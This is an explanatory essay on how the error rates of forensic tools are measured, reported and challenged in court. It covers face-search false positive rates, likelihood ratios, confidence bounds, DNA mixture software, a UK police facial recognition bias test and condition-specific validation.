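The same algorithm can look excellent in one mode and mediocre in the other. In October 2018, an algorithm from the Chinese company Yitu failed to put the right person first in 0.55% of mated searches of the 12-million-person gallery. With the threshold set for an FPIR of 0.001, it missed 11.1%, while the best algorithm missed 5.8%. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports an FNIR of 0.15% for NEC, a Japanese vendor, at the same FPIR. NIST uses several sets of images, so the comparison with 2018 is rough, but the technology has plainly improved a great deal. ID Tech Wire also says that NEC's systems identified people correctly 99.85% of the time. That figure covers only searches for people who were in the gallery, so it doesn't show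 what happens when the culprit isn't there.

**Gallery size.** Many algorithms search by comparing the probe with each of the N faces in turn. If each comparison with a wrong person has the same small chance of a false match, FMR, and the comparisons are independent, then, as NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* sets out:

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N ≈ N × FMR, when N × FMR is small

| Faces in the gallery | FPIR if FMR is one in a million |
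|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |

To keep the false positive identification rate (FPIR) at 0.25% in a gallery of 12 million people and 26.1 million photos, an algorithm needs a false match rate of about 1 in 10 billion comparisons. But a lawyer cannot always calculate FPIR from the false match rate, because a significant minority of algorithms do not search by separate comparisons, and some hold FPIR constant as the gallery grows. For these algorithms, only a direct test gives the FPIR.

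Misses rise much more slowly than false matches as a database grows. For NEC's most accurate algorithm in 2018, the rank-1 miss rate rose from 0.26% with 640,000 people in the database to 0.31% with 12 million. A vendor can therefore truthfully say that a larger database hardly affects misses, even though the risk of a false match for people who resemble the culprit may have grown many times over.

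The National Physical Laboratory gives both rates at eleven thresholds, so a lawyer who learns which threshold the police used can look up the approximate error rates. At a threshold of 2,343 the FPIR was 1%, and at 2,010 it was 5%. The officer may also be able to change the threshold during the search. Grother describes how a search in Clearview AI's product can return nothing at a threshold of 45. The officer can then try 42 and receive two leads. An FPIR measured at 45 does not apply to either lead.

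**Miss rate and rank.** A search that puts the right person fourth on a list of ten succeeds only if R, the number of top-ranked names considered, is at least 4. Imagine 1,000 mated searches that each return ten names. The right person comes first in 800, lower on the list in 120, and nowhere in 80. The miss rate is 20% at rank 1 and 8% at rank 10. An investigator with time to check ten people has good reason to prefer the rank 10 figure.

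Neither figure counts the innocent people on the lists. The searches returned 10,000 names, 920 right and 9,080 wrong, and FPIR leaves out all the wrong ones because it covers only non-mated searches. Selectivity, which the National Physical Laboratory's report defines as the average number of candidates above the threshold in a non-mated search, is useful but also leaves out mated searches. An evaluation of a tool that returns lists should therefore also state how many wrong people a typical mated search returns.

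A reviewer then has to pick from the list, so an error that leads to an arrest comes from both the algorithm and the reviewer. Grother illustrates this with the wrongful arrests of Robert Williams and Nijeer Parks. He also cites *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015), an experiment in which people checked lists of eight candidates produced by a passport-screening system and made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces. Passport officers who used the system daily did no better than students, but specially trained facial examiners did about 20 percentage points better. NIST's 2019 report does not address reviewers' errors. An evaluation that covers only the candidate list therefore leaves out a large part of the risk.

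The evaluator also decides which failures count as the tool's errors. When NIST inspected the remaining misses in 2018, it found that some came from profile views, pictures with no face in them and photos filed under the wrong name. Removing those images cut one algorithm's rank-50 miss rate from 0.25% to 0.08%. The corrected figure is a fairer measure of the algorithm on frontal portraits, but real police databases contain the same kinds of mistake, and NIST says users should add an allowance for them. An evaluation can solve this problem by publishing both figures, as NIST did.

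### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio has no single threshold at which it becomes wrong. The simplest measure of error is the rate of misleading evidence, which is the share of different-source comparisons with a ratio above 1 and the share of same-source comparisons with a ratio below 1. This measure treats a ratio of 2 and a ratio of 2 million against an innocent person as the same mistake, so evaluators should also report how often the ratio exceeds larger values, such as 100 or 10,000.

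Probability theory limits how often that should happen. If a tool's ratios are accurate, any result with a ratio of at least k is at least k times as probable when the samples share a source as when they don't. Adding up all such results gives:

P(LR ≥ k | different sources) ≤ P(LR ≥ k | same source) / k ≤ 1/k

A likelihood ratio of 1,000 or more should occur in at most 1 in 1,000 comparisons of different people. If it occurs in 10 out of 1,000 such comparisons in a large validation study, the tool is overstating the evidence, and a defence lawyer can argue this without seeing the source code.

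A Tippett plot shows the distribution of likelihood ratios a tool produced in a test. The horizontal axis gives the likelihood ratio, usually on a logarithmic scale. One curve shows the share of different-source comparisons with a ratio at least that high, and another shows the share of same-source comparisons that did. A lawyer can find the ratio from the case on the horizontal axis and read the height of the different-source curve there. If the height is zero, no different-source comparison in the test had a ratio that high, which is more reassuring the more of these comparisons the test included.

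Cllr, the score that the organisers of forensic_eval_01 used, averages the penalties on same-source and different-source ratios into one number. Suppose a small test has four same-speaker pairs with ratios of 1,000, 100, 10 and 0.5. The penalties are 0.001, 0.014, 0.138 and 1.585, which average 0.435. Of the four different-speaker pairs, three have ratios of 1/1,000, 1/100 and 1/10, and the fourth has a misleading ratio.

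| Ratio for the fourth different-speaker pair | Misleading different-speaker results | Cllr |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 1 in 4 | 0.79 |
| 2,000 | 1 in 4 | 1.61 |

The rate of misleading evidence is the same in every row. But in the last row, one badly wrong likelihood ratio gives the tool a worse score than 1, which is the score of a tool that always reports a ratio of 1.

Cllr is better for comparing systems than for explaining a case, because it mixes the two kinds of error and a moderate score can hide one enormous mistake among thousands of good results. An evaluation should report separately how much of the score comes from poor separation of the two groups and how much comes from ratios that are too large or too small. It should also state how the testers handled ratios of exactly 0, which DNA software can return for someone it excludes. If that person was in fact a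 contributor, the penalty is infinite, so dropping the zeros removes the worst false negatives from the score. The most useful items for a defence lawyer are the Tippett plot and the largest ratio that the tool gave to a wrong person.

### Zero errors is not an error rate of zero

If a tool makes no false positives in 100 tests, its true rate might still be 1%, because a tool with that rate passes 100 independent tests without error about 37% of the time. The upper confidence bound is the highest rate still compatible with the result. At the usual 95% level, it is the rate p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

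(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For n = 100, p is 2.95%, or about 3%. The same formula shows how large a test must be to support a claim.

| Tests with no errors | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

When there are some errors, the calculation is longer but the idea is the same. Five false positives in 100 tests give an estimated false positive rate of 5%, with an upper bound of about 10%.

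PCAST argued that experts should tell juries the upper bound on an error rate as well as the estimate, because a small study can easily underestimate the rate. Its main example was fingerprints. In an FBI-backed study, examiners made 6 false positives in 3,628 conclusive comparisons of prints from different people, or 1 in 604, with an upper bound of 1 in 306. In a Miami-Dade police study, examiners made 42 in 995, or 1 in 24, with an upper bound of 1 in 18. As many as 35 of those 42 may have been clerical mistakes, and excluding them lowers the bound to about 1 in 73. A false match harms a defendant just as much when its cause is clerical, so an evaluator should exclude clerical mistakes only if the laboratory has a procedure that would catch them.

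The bound is deliberately pessimistic, so giving a jury only the bound could be unfair to the prosecution. This is a reason to report the observed error rate as well. The concern is weaker when a vendor reports "no errors" from a short test, because the bound is then the only informative number.

The formula assumes that the tests are independent, and they often aren't. The National Physical Laboratory found no false positives in 3,914 non-mated searches at any threshold of 3,052 or higher, but did not give a confidence bound. If the searches were independent, the bound would be 0.08%, or about 1 in 1,300. But the searches used photos of only 401 people, and several photos of the same face are likely to succeed or fail together. Counting people instead of searches gives a bound of about 0.7%, or 1 in 134. The right bound is probably between the two.

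Two other choices by the laboratory favoured a result with no errors. First, it picked its perfect range after seeing the scores, the highest of which in any non-mated search was 3,051. A fairer test would fix the threshold first and then count the errors on new people. Second, the laboratory left out comparisons between a pair of identical twins, who scored as high against each other as two samples from the same person typically do. Had it kept them, the false positive rate at a threshold of 3,500 would probably not have been zero. The laboratory disclosed both choices, so readers can work this out.

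A confidence bound accounts only for random variation among samples like those in the test, not for evidence of worse quality. The probe photos in the British test were mostly sharp and well framed, so even the more cautious bound cannot be relied on for a defendant identified from a blurred surveillance still.

### What the rate does not say about one defendant

An FPIR of 1% means that 1% of searches for people who are not in the database return somebody. It does not mean that a person the search returned has a 1% chance of being innocent, because that chance also depends on how often the people the police search for are in the database.

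Suppose a police force runs 1,000 face searches with an FPIR of 1% and an FNIR of 10%, and a search that misses the right person returns nobody.

| | 200 of the 1,000 people are in the database | 20 of the 1,000 are in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Correct hits | 180 | 18 |
| False hits | 8 | 9.8 |
| Share of hits that are false | 4.3% | 35.3% |

The software and both of its error rates are the same in each column. In general, if p is the share of searches that are mated:

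Share of hits that are false = FPIR × (1 − p) / [FPIR × (1 − p) + (1 − FNIR) × p]

A likelihood ratio gives the same result. A hit is 90 times more probable when the person is in the database than when he is not (90% against 1%), so it multiplies the odds that he is in it by 90. Starting odds of 200 to 800 become 22.5 to 1, but starting odds of 20 to 980 become only about 1.8 to 1.

A laboratory test cannot measure p, because p depends on the crimes the force investigates, whose photos its database contains and how selectively officers use the software. Sometimes a force can estimate p from the share of its past searches that led to an identification confirmed by independent evidence, such as fingerprints. If the force has never counted these identifications, its officers cannot say how many of their hits are wrong, and the lawyer can question them about that.

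Even when calculated correctly, the share of false hits is an average over a group, and the probability that a particular defendant's hit is false may be higher or lower. An alibi raises that probability, and possession of the stolen goods lowers it. Both the prosecution and the defence can adjust the figure for such evidence. A prosecutor can fairly say that a 35% share of false hits does not apply to a defendant when there is strong independent evidence against them, but not when the hit is the only evidence.

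### What jurors make of the numbers

An error rate helps the defence at trial only if jurors understand it and give it weight. In *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence* (Garrett, Crozier and Grady, 2020), 897 people recruited online read testimony about either a fingerprint or a voice comparison. Some also read about error rates or likelihood ratios. People voted "guilty" less often on voice evidence than on fingerprint evidence. Reading about error rates cut the odds of a guilty vote by about two thirds in the fingerprint case but had no clear effect in the voice case. This is probably because people already doubted voice comparison, so they learned little from the error rate.

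*How Jurors Evaluate Fingerprint Evidence* (Garrett and Mitchell, 2013) reports an earlier pair of experiments that varied the words the examiner used for a match, from a plain statement to a claim of near certainty. The wording made little difference, but participants gave the evidence less weight if the examiner admitted that an error was possible, whether in direct testimony or in cross-examination. A defence lawyer may therefore gain more from making the expert state an error rate than from arguing about whether the expert may say "match".

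Likelihood ratios are harder to convey. In *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics*, Thompson and Newman (2015) presented DNA or shoeprint evidence of varying strength to 541 people. Verdicts followed the strength of the DNA evidence however the expert expressed it. With shoeprints, they did so only when the expert gave the probability that a random person's shoe would match, not a likelihood ratio or its verbal equivalent. Many participants also misread the statistic as the probability that the defendant was the source. Martire and colleagues (2013) found that when an expert expressed weak support for the prosecution in words, people tended to treat it as evidence for the defence.

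These results suggest some rules for wording, although the participants read short summaries and decided alone, and none of the experiments tested face search or gunshot detection. Counts are probably safer than percentages. Lindsey, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (2003), in *Communicating Statistical DNA Evidence*, found that law students and legal professionals reasoned far better about DNA matches when they saw the numbers as counts of people. An expert could say, "We searched for 1,000 people who were not in the database, and the software named somebody for ten of them." The expert should then give the upper bound and say how many searches the force runs for people who are not in its database, or that this number is unknown.

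An expert who reports a likelihood ratio should state both hypotheses and say that the ratio is not the probability that the defendant is the source. The expert can then report how often the tool gave a ratio at least that high for people who were not the source. This error rate can be read directly from the Tippett plot, and jurors seem to find it easier to use than the ratio itself.

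## Error rates for each condition, including the defendant's

An error rate is an average over the samples that the testers chose, so they can change it without changing the software. Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 comparisons between DNA mixtures and people who did not contribute to them, and the program wrongly supports a link in three, a false positive rate of 0.3%. If the laboratory adds 9,000 comparisons with easy two-person mixtures and finds no further errors, the rate falls to 0.03%, but the risk of a false link is unchanged for a defendant whose sample contains DNA from four people.

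In this invented test, all three false positives came from the 100 comparisons with four-person mixtures that held little DNA. The false positive rate for those comparisons is 3%, ten times the average of 0.3%, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 7.6%. The other 900 comparisons produced no errors, so the upper bound on their rate is about 0.3%. The average therefore overstates the error rate for most defendants and greatly understates it for those whose cases involve low-DNA, four-person mixtures.

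The laboratory could have prevented the problem by publishing a table like this one, which also includes 600 comparisons with people who did contribute. The figures in brackets are upper bounds.

| Mixture | Non-contributors tested | False positives | Contributors tested | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, ample DNA | 300 | 0, or 0% (1.0%) | 100 | 0, or 0% (3.0%) |
| Two people, little DNA | 150 | 0, or 0% (2.0%) | 100 | 2, or 2% (6.2%) |
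| Three people, ample DNA | 200 | 0, or 0% (1.5%) | 100 | 0, or 0% (3.0%) |
| Three people, little DNA | 150 | 0, or 0% (2.0%) | 100 | 5, or 5% (10.2%) |
| Four people, ample DNA | 100 | 0, or 0% (3.0%) | 100 | 1, or 1% (4.7%) |
| Four people, little DNA | 100 | 3, or 3% (7.6%) | 100 | 10, or 10% (16.4%) |
| All | 1,000 | 3, or 0.3% (0.8%) | 600 | 18, or 3% (4.4%) |

A lawyer can find the row that fits the case and read off both rates. The number of tests in each row matters as much as the rates. The program made no false positives on four-person mixtures with ample DNA, but with only 100 tests the true rate could be as high as 3%. Even if the amount of DNA made no difference to four-person mixtures, all three errors would fall in the low-DNA half by chance about one time in eight. So the prosecution cannot use this table to show that ample DNA prevents these errors.

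The evaluation also has to define its conditions in numbers, because "little DNA" doesn't specify an amount. It should report how many different mixtures each row contains, since 100 comparisons might be one mixture compared with 100 people, and count inconclusive answers separately for each row.

The right row is sometimes uncertain, because the number of contributors is an estimate. If the case report gives the number as "three or possibly four people", the lawyer should read both rows and ask the prosecution's expert to justify using the one more favourable to the prosecution.

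### What makes a DNA mixture hard

**Number of contributors.** At each point a laboratory examines, a person has at most two different alleles, so five peaks at one point mean at least three people. But people often share alleles, so four people may leave no more than six peaks at any point, and the mixture then looks as if it came from three.

**Amount of DNA.** A human cell holds about 6.6 picograms (trillionths of a gram) of DNA, so a 100-picogram sample is roughly 15 cells' worth. If the defendant supposedly left a tenth of it, the laboratory has about a cell and a half's worth of his DNA. Some of his alleles will probably be missing by chance, and the software has to allow for that.

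**Contributor proportions.** The laboratory copies the DNA many times before measuring it, and the copying creates small false peaks, called stutter, beside the real ones. A stutter peak is often around a tenth as high as the real peak beside it. If one person left ten times as much DNA as another, the minor contributor's real peaks may be no taller than the major contributor's stutter.

Heat, damp and sunlight degrade DNA by breaking it into shorter pieces. The longer stretches that the laboratory examines disappear first, so part of the profile weakens while the rest still looks normal. A sample can therefore contain plenty of DNA in total but very little of it intact.

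Two full siblings have a one in four chance of inheriting the same pair of alleles at any given point in their DNA. The usual alternative hypothesis is that an unrelated person contributed, so the program can produce a high likelihood ratio for a man whose brother left the DNA. A test that uses only unrelated non-contributors will not detect this error.

The laboratory's settings can also affect the results. Abebe and colleagues cite a study by Matthews and colleagues in which changing one parameter, a measure of genetic diversity in the population, substantially changed the likelihood ratios from different programs.

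These factors compound each other. A mixture from four people is manageable if each left a lot of DNA, and a tiny sample is manageable if it came from one person. A table that reports error rates separately by number of contributors and by amount of DNA can therefore leave out the error rate for tiny samples from several people.

In 2016, PCAST concluded that published studies had established the validity of probabilistic genotyping only for mixtures of up to three people in which the minor contributor supplied at least 20% of the intact DNA and the total amount of DNA was above the method's minimum. This limit reflects the studies available at the time. The programs may also be valid for harder mixtures, but PCAST's conclusion put the burden on developers and laboratories to produce results for them.

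Thirty-one laboratories responded by pooling 2,825 mixtures of three to six people that they had used to check STRmix. *Internal validation of STRmix* (Bright and colleagues, 2018) reports that likelihood ratios became less decisive, for contributors and non-contributors alike, when a person contributed less DNA or the mixture had more contributors. A sound program should behave this way, because weaker data should give weaker evidence. The study extends the evidence well past PCAST's limit of three people, but a defence lawyer still needs the number of non-contributors who scored above 1, above 100 and above 10,000 in the condition that matches the case.

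The 2021 draft of NIST's *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues) concluded that too little data was public for outsiders to assess how reliable mixture interpretation is, including interpretation by software. NIST published the final version in December 2024, after receiving 63 sets of comments and taking account of several later studies. A NIST supplement summarises the public validation data and proficiency tests, so it is a good place to check what exists for a particular program.

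The draft also reports a total of 80 false negatives and 18 false positives in 110,408 possible responses, across 69 sets of proficiency tests in which laboratories analyse mock evidence. Bille, Coble and colleagues re-examined those errors in *Study of CTS DNA Proficiency Tests with Regard to DNA Mixture Interpretation* (2022). Whatever caused the errors, the total combines contributors with non-contributors and easy mixtures with hard ones, so it does not show the error rate for each condition.

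### The UK police face search

The best recent example of a published table of error rates by condition comes from face recognition. UK police forces search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs, with an algorithm from the German company Cognitec. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, commissioned a test of the algorithm and published the result in December 2025.

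The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test, in which the laboratory used the same volunteers and kinds of photo as in its Idemia test and searched about 180,000 images balanced by sex and ethnicity. With no threshold, the right person came first in 99.9% of the searches for people who were in the database.

The table gives the false positive identification rate (FPIR) by the sex and ethnicity of the person in the probe photo.

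| Threshold | Everyone | White men | White women | Asian men | Asian women | Black men | Black women | Right person found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.9% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 97.4% |
| 0.80 | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 5.3% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 9.9% | 99.0% |
| 0.75 | 13.1% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 15.8% | 20.9% | 6.2% | 38.5% | 99.5% |
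| 0.70 | 32.6% | 8.4% | 14.9% | 38.6% | 48.0% | 26.8% | 71.6% | 99.8% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the average error rate is 2.7%, but the rate is 9.9% for Black women and close to zero for White men. Rates for broad groups also mislead. The rate for all Black people is 5.5%, but for Black men it is 0.4%, so a lawyer who quoted 5.5% on behalf of a Black man would overstate the risk about fourteenfold. The rate also varied with age, at 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41.

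Ratios between groups are a poor substitute for the rates themselves. Black women had about 99 times the false positive rate of White women at a threshold of 0.80, 12 times at 0.75 and 5 times at 0.70. The gap between the two rates grew from 10 percentage points to 57 as the threshold fell, but a reader who saw only the ratios would think the problem had shrunk. The ratio of 99 also depends on White women's rate of 0.1%, which the laboratory could measure only roughly.

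The laboratory published standard errors alongside the rates, which few evaluators do. The standard error for Black women at 0.80 is 2.6 percentage points, which puts the one-sided upper bound at roughly 14%. The test included 60 Black women, with around 590 searches among them if each had the average of about ten. If those searches had been independent, the standard error would have been about 1.2 points. They therefore provide about as much information as 130 independent searches. Treating all of them as independent would have made the estimate look about twice as precise as it is.

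These rates are broken down by the demographic group of the person in the probe photo, but an error harms the person whose photo the search returns. The laboratory notes that most candidates belong to the same group as the person in the probe. It also estimated who the false candidates would be if the probe photos followed the pattern of arrests in England and Wales. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up about 9% of the top-ranked false candidates and White men 29%, while their shares of the arrests are 1% and 69%. The laboratory adds that the mix of people police search for can affect the outcome more than the algorithm's bias does.

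None of these rates transfers directly to a real search. The real database is about a hundred times larger than the one in the test, which should increase false positives. Real probe photos are also worse, which may reduce false positives by lowering everybody's score. Nobody has published a similar table for blurred surveillance stills searched against the full database, the condition a defendant's lawyer would most like to know about.

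### What the police did with the results

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) said that at the police's operational setting the algorithm finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database, but that "in a limited set of circumstances" some groups are more likely to appear wrongly in the results. It did not name the setting, and Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that the Home Office and police chiefs refused to disclose it. The published table narrows it down, because the algorithm finds the right person that often only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower. At those thresholds the false positive rate for Black women was at least 9.9%.

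Wilding and Boffey also obtained documents showing that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates UK forces, ordered a higher threshold but reversed the order the next month after forces complained about losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14%.

That drop is hard to reconcile with the laboratory's results. Even the strictest threshold in the table lost only about 8% of correct matches in the test, whereas the police lost three quarters of their results. If their threshold was no stricter than 0.90, either most of the lost candidates were the wrong people, or real photos score far lower than the test photos. The defence would want to know which, and the police could find out by checking a sample of the lost results against cases they have since solved.

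The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, had regular contact with the Home Office and police but did not hear about the bias until days before publication, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee local forces, said that police had put the technology into use without adequate safeguards. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that police were using version 5.5 of the software when 5.9 was current, and that Cognitec said its upgrades had greatly reduced bias. The table therefore gives little information about a search on a newer version.

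The Home Office bought a replacement algorithm and said police could use it at settings with no significant variation between groups. It also asked the police inspectorate to investigate, and the inspectorate reported in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that the inspectorate found the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that some investigators did not know its results were intelligence, not evidence. Officers had also submitted blurred photos and photos showing several faces. Police ran 291,341 retrospective facial recognition searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a vendor's account of the same inspection.

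Wilding and Boffey write that police had not reported any wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, although nobody knows how many people officers questioned after a wrong match. The Home Office defends the searches by saying that trained staff check every candidate by eye. These checks may well catch many errors, but the laboratory tested only the algorithm, so no published error rate covers the algorithm and the checker together for any group.

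### Robust adversarial testing

A published table of error rates helps only if the testers chose conditions that fit the case. In robust adversarial testing, the defence chooses the conditions. Abebe and colleagues give a five-part formal definition of this method.

- The tool is a function A that turns each input into an output. For DNA software, the output is a likelihood ratio.
- The data universe Z is the set of all possible inputs. For DNA software, an input is a crime scene profile together with the defendant's profile.
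- A distribution Q is a kind of input drawn from Z, such as two-person mixtures. In practice, a set of test samples stands in for it.
- The family F is the collection of distributions that the defence selects.
- The check function, check(A, Q), measures the tool's performance on Q and returns Pass or Fail.

The rule is then:

A passes if check(A, Q) = Pass for every Q in F

One failure anywhere in the family is enough to fail the tool, and good performance on other groups cannot make up for it. Abebe and colleagues mention a variant that reports the worst error rate, but they prefer Pass or Fail because a judge or jury eventually has to decide whether to rely on the tool.

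Their example is a case with a two-person mixture containing 100 to 200 picograms of DNA, in which one person probably left two to four times as much as the other. The family has three distributions:

| Distribution | Mixtures it contains |
|---|---|
| Q1 | Two contributors, 100 to 200 picograms of DNA |
| Q2 | Two contributors, analysed on equipment from the same manufacturer as in the case |
| Q3 | Two contributors, with a ratio between 2:1 and 4:1 |

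All three match the defendant's sample, each on a different feature, and a tool might pass on two and fail on the third.

The defence first assembles the data universe for the test. Ideally this would contain every possible sample, but Abebe and colleagues suggest pooling the data from existing validation studies. One public collection, PROVEDIt, has several hundred DNA mixtures from two, three and four people. The defence then picks features of the defendant's evidence and selects the test items that share them. If the sample held 100 picograms of DNA, the matching items might be those with 95 to 105. The defence repeats this for single features and for combinations of two or more.

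The last step is to choose the performance measure, such as the false positive rate, and the pass mark. Abebe and colleagues let the defence set both, guided by what the relevant scientists currently accept, and they expect the standard to rise as tools improve. If scientists have no accepted measure for a task, that is a reason to challenge the evidence.

The invented DNA test shows why combinations of conditions matter. Suppose the defendant's sample is a four-person mixture with little DNA, and the defence requires an upper bound below 5%.

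| Test items that match the case on | Tests | False positives | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of contributors | 200 | 3 | 3.8% | Pass |
| Amount of DNA | 400 | 3 | 1.9% | Pass |
| Both | 100 | 3 | 7.6% | Fail |

The tool passes on each feature separately but fails on the combination, so it fails overall. With a pass mark of 10%, it would pass on all of them. The outcome depends on the pass mark, which nobody has agreed on, and Abebe and colleagues acknowledge that the choice is sensitive and open to dispute.

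### Small groups, selective testing and cost

Prosecutors can fairly complain that narrow groups often contain too few tests to give a tight bound on the error rate. Ten tests without an error give an upper bound of 26%, and even a tool that never errs needs at least 59 tests to show a rate below 5%. Under Abebe and colleagues' rule, a group too small to give a confident estimate counts as a failed check.

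I think this is right in principle, since the prosecution is asking the jury to trust the result, and Rule 702 already requires it to show reliability. But it can harm some defendants, because rare kinds of evidence will always have few tests, and a judge who applied the same rule to both sides would also exclude a result that cleared someone. A judge could reasonably demand less when the defence offers the result, because a false negative and a false positive have different consequences in a criminal trial.

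The defence could also choose only groups in which the tool is known to fail. In the extreme case, the family would contain a single sample that the tool got wrong. Abebe and colleagues reply that the rules of evidence exclude irrelevant tests. Those rules would stop a lawyer from using five-person mixtures in a two-person case, but evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency" to make a fact that matters more or less probable. Most of the twenty or so factors that affect DNA software would meet that standard, so a lawyer could try them all and present the worst result.

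A better safeguard is to choose the factors before anyone sees the results. In the invented test, if the three errors had fallen at random among the 1,000 comparisons, the chance of all three landing in the four-person, low-DNA group would be about 1 in 1,000. The chance of all three landing in the same group, whichever of the six it was, would be about 1 in 23. An expert who named the group in advance from the case file can use the first figure, but one who picked the group with the highest error rate after seeing the results has to use the second.

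Someone must still choose the factors, and a laboratory could choose categories so broad that they hide a weakness, for example by putting all mixtures of three or more people in one row. Even with neutral factors, a good tool can fail a check through bad luck, and this becomes more likely as the number of factors grows. Twenty factors give 20 single-feature groups and 190 pairs. If a good tool has a 5% chance of failing each check through bad luck, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one of 20 independent checks. Testers can correct for this by making each check harder to fail, but the National Physical Laboratory points out that such corrections can also conceal real differences. Abebe and colleagues do not resolve what happens when the two sides disagree about the groups, so a judge would have to decide.

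Statistical models offer a way around small groups. Instead of estimating each row separately, a statistician fits one equation to all the tests, such as:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × contributors + c × log(amount of DNA) + d × contributors × log(amount of DNA)

Here p is the error rate, and the data determine a, b, c and d. The last term lets the effect of low DNA grow with the number of contributors. Results from three-person mixtures then help to estimate the rate for four-person mixtures, which tightens the bound.

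The model is hard to fit because good tools make few errors. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten errors for each factor, so a model with five factors needs about 50. At an error rate of 0.3%, that takes nearly 17,000 tests. For DNA and voice software, a statistician can model the likelihood ratios instead of the errors, so that every test provides useful information. But any model of this kind assumes that performance changes smoothly across conditions. If a program fails suddenly, for example because its simulation stops too early on five-person mixtures, the model will spread the failure across neighbouring conditions and understate it where it occurs. The evaluation should therefore report the raw counts next to the modelled rates.

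Testing every combination of conditions thoroughly is impractical, and no laboratory should claim to have done it. Five factors with three levels each make 243 combinations. To show a false positive rate below 1%, a laboratory needs about 300 tests with no false positives for each combination, or 72,900 in total. If it settles for showing this for every pair of conditions, a balanced design needs only 2,700 tests, because each mixture counts towards ten different pairs. But each full combination then has only about 11 tests, and even with no false positives, 11 tests can only show that the rate is below 24%.

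A laboratory can use software to compare one mixture with thousands of non-contributors overnight, but all those comparisons share the same mixture, so we learn little from them about how the program would perform on a different one. Making many different mixtures takes more work, which laboratories can share, as the 31 that pooled their STRmix data did. But pooled results are averages across laboratories with different equipment, settings and staff, and a defendant needs to know whether the laboratory in his case did as well as the rest. The pooled results should therefore include a row for each laboratory.

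## Records of how the tool was built, tested and run

A low error rate in a laboratory's tests counts against a defendant only if the laboratory handled the evidence in the same way as its test samples. A defence expert can check this from records of the tool, the tests and the run that produced the result in the case. Some public defenders have asked for such records and learned that nobody kept them, so a published evaluation should list which records the developer and the laboratory keep.

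### The documents and the questions they answer

| Subject | Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Exact version, such as 2.7.0 and not just 2.7 | Do the published tests and the known faults apply to the program in this case? |
| Tool | Description of the training data | Do the training data overlap with the test samples, or lack samples like this one? |
| Tool | Intended use | Did police use the tool for a purpose its developer never planned or tested? |
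| Tool | Known failures | Is the evidence of a kind on which the tool does badly? |
| Tool | Bug reports | Could a coding error have changed this result? |
| Tool | Change log | What has the developer altered since the tests? |
| Tests | Protocol, dated before the tests | Did the testers fix the threshold and the pass mark before they saw any results? |
| Tests | Exclusions, with reasons | Did the testers drop samples like this one? |
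| Tests | Raw results, one line per test | What is the error rate on samples like this one? |
| Tests | Analysis code | Did the testers calculate the published rates correctly? |
| Case | Input before and after editing | Did an operator change the evidence? |
| Case | Settings | Are they the settings that the laboratory tested? |
| Case | Operator choices, with reasons | Would another reasonable choice have changed the result? |
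| Case | Every candidate returned, with scores | Who else might be the culprit? |
| Case | Time-stamped log of every run | Did the operator make runs that the report leaves out? |
| Case | Software, input files and random seed | Can a second expert obtain the same result? |

The raw results are probably the most valuable item, because an expert can regroup them to match the case. For DNA software, the file needs one line per comparison, giving the number of contributors, the amount of DNA, the share left by the person being compared, whether that person actually contributed, and the likelihood ratio. With that file, a defence expert could do much of a robust adversarial test without running the software. The file need not contain anyone's genetic profile, so privacy is a weak reason for withholding it.

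In a face search, the list of candidates is evidence. If the software gave the defendant a score of 0.81 and someone else 0.83, the other person is a possible suspect, and the defence can ask why the officer did not choose that person.

Operators sometimes have good reasons to edit an input, but the original can be lost. Under New York City's *STRmix 2.7 software instructions* (2026), an analyst who finds a non-numeric value in an input file corrects it in a program such as Notepad. If nobody can determine the correct value, the analyst removes the data for that location. The analyst then saves the edited file over the original. The instrument's own data should still exist, but an outside expert cannot see what the analyst changed unless the laboratory also keeps the unedited file.

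The log matters partly because it shows the order of events. An analyst who has already seen the defendant's profile may unintentionally choose a number of contributors that fits it. Wood and Adams's training outline for defence lawyers lists whether the analyst had the suspect's profile as a point to raise about mixtures.

### Why each laboratory has to run its own tests

DNA software works on a list of peaks, and the same DNA produces different peaks in different laboratories. Peak heights depend on the chemical kit, the number of times the laboratory copies the DNA and the sensitivity of its instrument. STRmix therefore has six settings that each laboratory must determine from its own data. These include the usual size of stutter peaks and the drop-in rate, which is how often an allele appears that came from no contributor.

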